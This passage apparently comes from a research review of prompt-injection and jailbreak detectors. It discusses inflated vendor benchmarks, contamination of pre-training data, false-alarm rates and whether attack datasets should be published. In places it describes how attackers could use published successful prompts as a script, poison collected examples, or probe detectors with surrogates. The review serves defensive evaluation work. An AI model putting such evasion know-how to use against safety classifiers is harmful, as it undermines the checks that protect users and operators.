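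Vendors' own comparisons need more caution. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports an F1 of 97.4% for a detector made by the authors' employer, Constellation Network, when it flags 1% of harmless prompts. Most of the 12,111 test prompts, drawn from 16 public collections, were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 84.4%. The 97.4% comes from ordinary cross-validation, which Fomin found too optimistic. To compare their detector with Lakera Guard, Goehausen and Sousa used published figures for Lakera Guard instead of rerunning it, and sometimes adjusted their own detector's threshold on the test prompts. They acknowledge that this slightly favors their detector.

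None of these results isolates the effect of keeping training data secret, because the products also differ in design and purpose, as do the proprietary classifier and the public rule list at the beginning. PIGuard's result shows that an open detector can compete with a commercial one on public tests. But at least one of the two injection collections has been public since 2023, so the makers of either detector could have trained on it.

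### Publishing attacks or keeping them private

The strongest argument for publishing attacks is that outsiders need them to find out whether detectors work. Fomin could run the leave-one-dataset-out test only because many organisations had released their data. If each had kept its data private, each could have reported excellent cross-validation results that nobody could check against other organisations' attacks.

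Publishing attacks also helps defenders who have no data of their own. An early version of GuardNet had an F1 of 0.46 on unfamiliar prompts. Neves and colleagues raised this to 0.87 by adding more public datasets, without changing the architecture. When they later removed datasets whose licences were too restrictive, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered little of the loss. A small company may therefore need permission to use published attacks as well as access to them.

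Holding attacks back can preserve a clean test as well as prevent rehearsal. Goehausen and Sousa say that well-known injection datasets almost certainly appear in the pre-training data of the language models on which modern detectors are built. A detector's underlying model may therefore have been trained on the test examples before the detector's own training began. Leaving a dataset out of that later training does not remove it from the underlying model, so even Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out figures may be somewhat too high.

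Daniel Miessler, a security practitioner and writer, argues against withholding attack prompts because capable attackers already have them. This is convincing for collections from games, since attackers wrote every prompt, but less convincing for weaker attackers. Each player had only their own attempts, whereas a published collection gives everyone the whole set, often with a record of which attempts worked. The unskilled attackers whom Swire described could use the successful prompts as a script. Miessler's argument also doesn't apply to the harmless half of a training set.

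A publisher can limit access to a dataset without keeping it secret. Waibl and colleagues released their datasets to people who request access, partly because one contains real harmful answers from a language model. Controlled access should also keep the prompts out of most pre-training data for longer, though any approved user could leak them.

### Private additions and a private test set

A detector's maker can train it on public attacks, add private examples, and test it on unpublished prompts. Constellation Network does the first two. Goehausen and Sousa say that the version it sells was trained further on internal data, so it may perform differently from the version in their published results. When a maker adds private data, customers can no longer rely on public test results to judge the product.

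The most useful private data to add may be harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. They used a public collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions to set one detector's threshold so that it would flag 5% of harmless prompts. At that threshold, it flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, depending on the language model. A service that received 10,000 harmless prompts a day would have expected 500 false alarms and had up to 2,700. It could have set the threshold correctly using examples of its own traffic, which few outsiders could have copied.

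Training on private attacks is less certain to help. Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing a detector's reference examples to cover one family of jailbreaks better could weaken its coverage of others, just as training PDFrate to resist one attack left it open to another. Attackers may also have written some of the examples that a detector's maker collects, and can use them to mislead the next version.

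It isn't clear how much private data a maker must add to hinder an attacker who has the public part. Klein and Peters's results with malware variants suggest that a small addition can change which inputs get through, since local files made up only about 2% of each training set. Chance may explain part of the difference in which variants got through, however. A surrogate trained on the public part might still show an attacker which changes to try, as the poor surrogates did in the attacks on PDFrate.

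A private test set gives an accurate result only if its prompts are new to the detector. Language models are a convenient source of new prompts, but they leave traces in what they write. When Waibl and colleagues first tested filters for harmful content, a small model from the company Mistral caught 97% of harmful prompts, far more than the other filters. Another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After a model from outside the test paraphrased the ones Mistral's model wrote, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores hardly changed. A developer that uses the same language model to write its private test and its private training data could therefore get an inflated score even if nothing has leaked.

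The test set must also be large enough. If a detector is right 92% of the time, the margin of error is about eight percentage points on a test of 50 prompts and less than one point on a test of 5,000. Neves and colleagues say that their 50 prompts could guide design decisions but not support statistical claims. A fixed set of attacks, whether public or private, also overstates how well a detector will resist people who change their attacks in response to it.

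Customers cannot check a score that a maker reports on its own secret prompts. An independent organisation could hold the test set instead and run every detector on it, as Waibl and colleagues did with their own prompts before releasing them. It would have to replace the prompts from time to time, because the maker of a detector that runs on its own server would receive every test prompt and could keep them for training.
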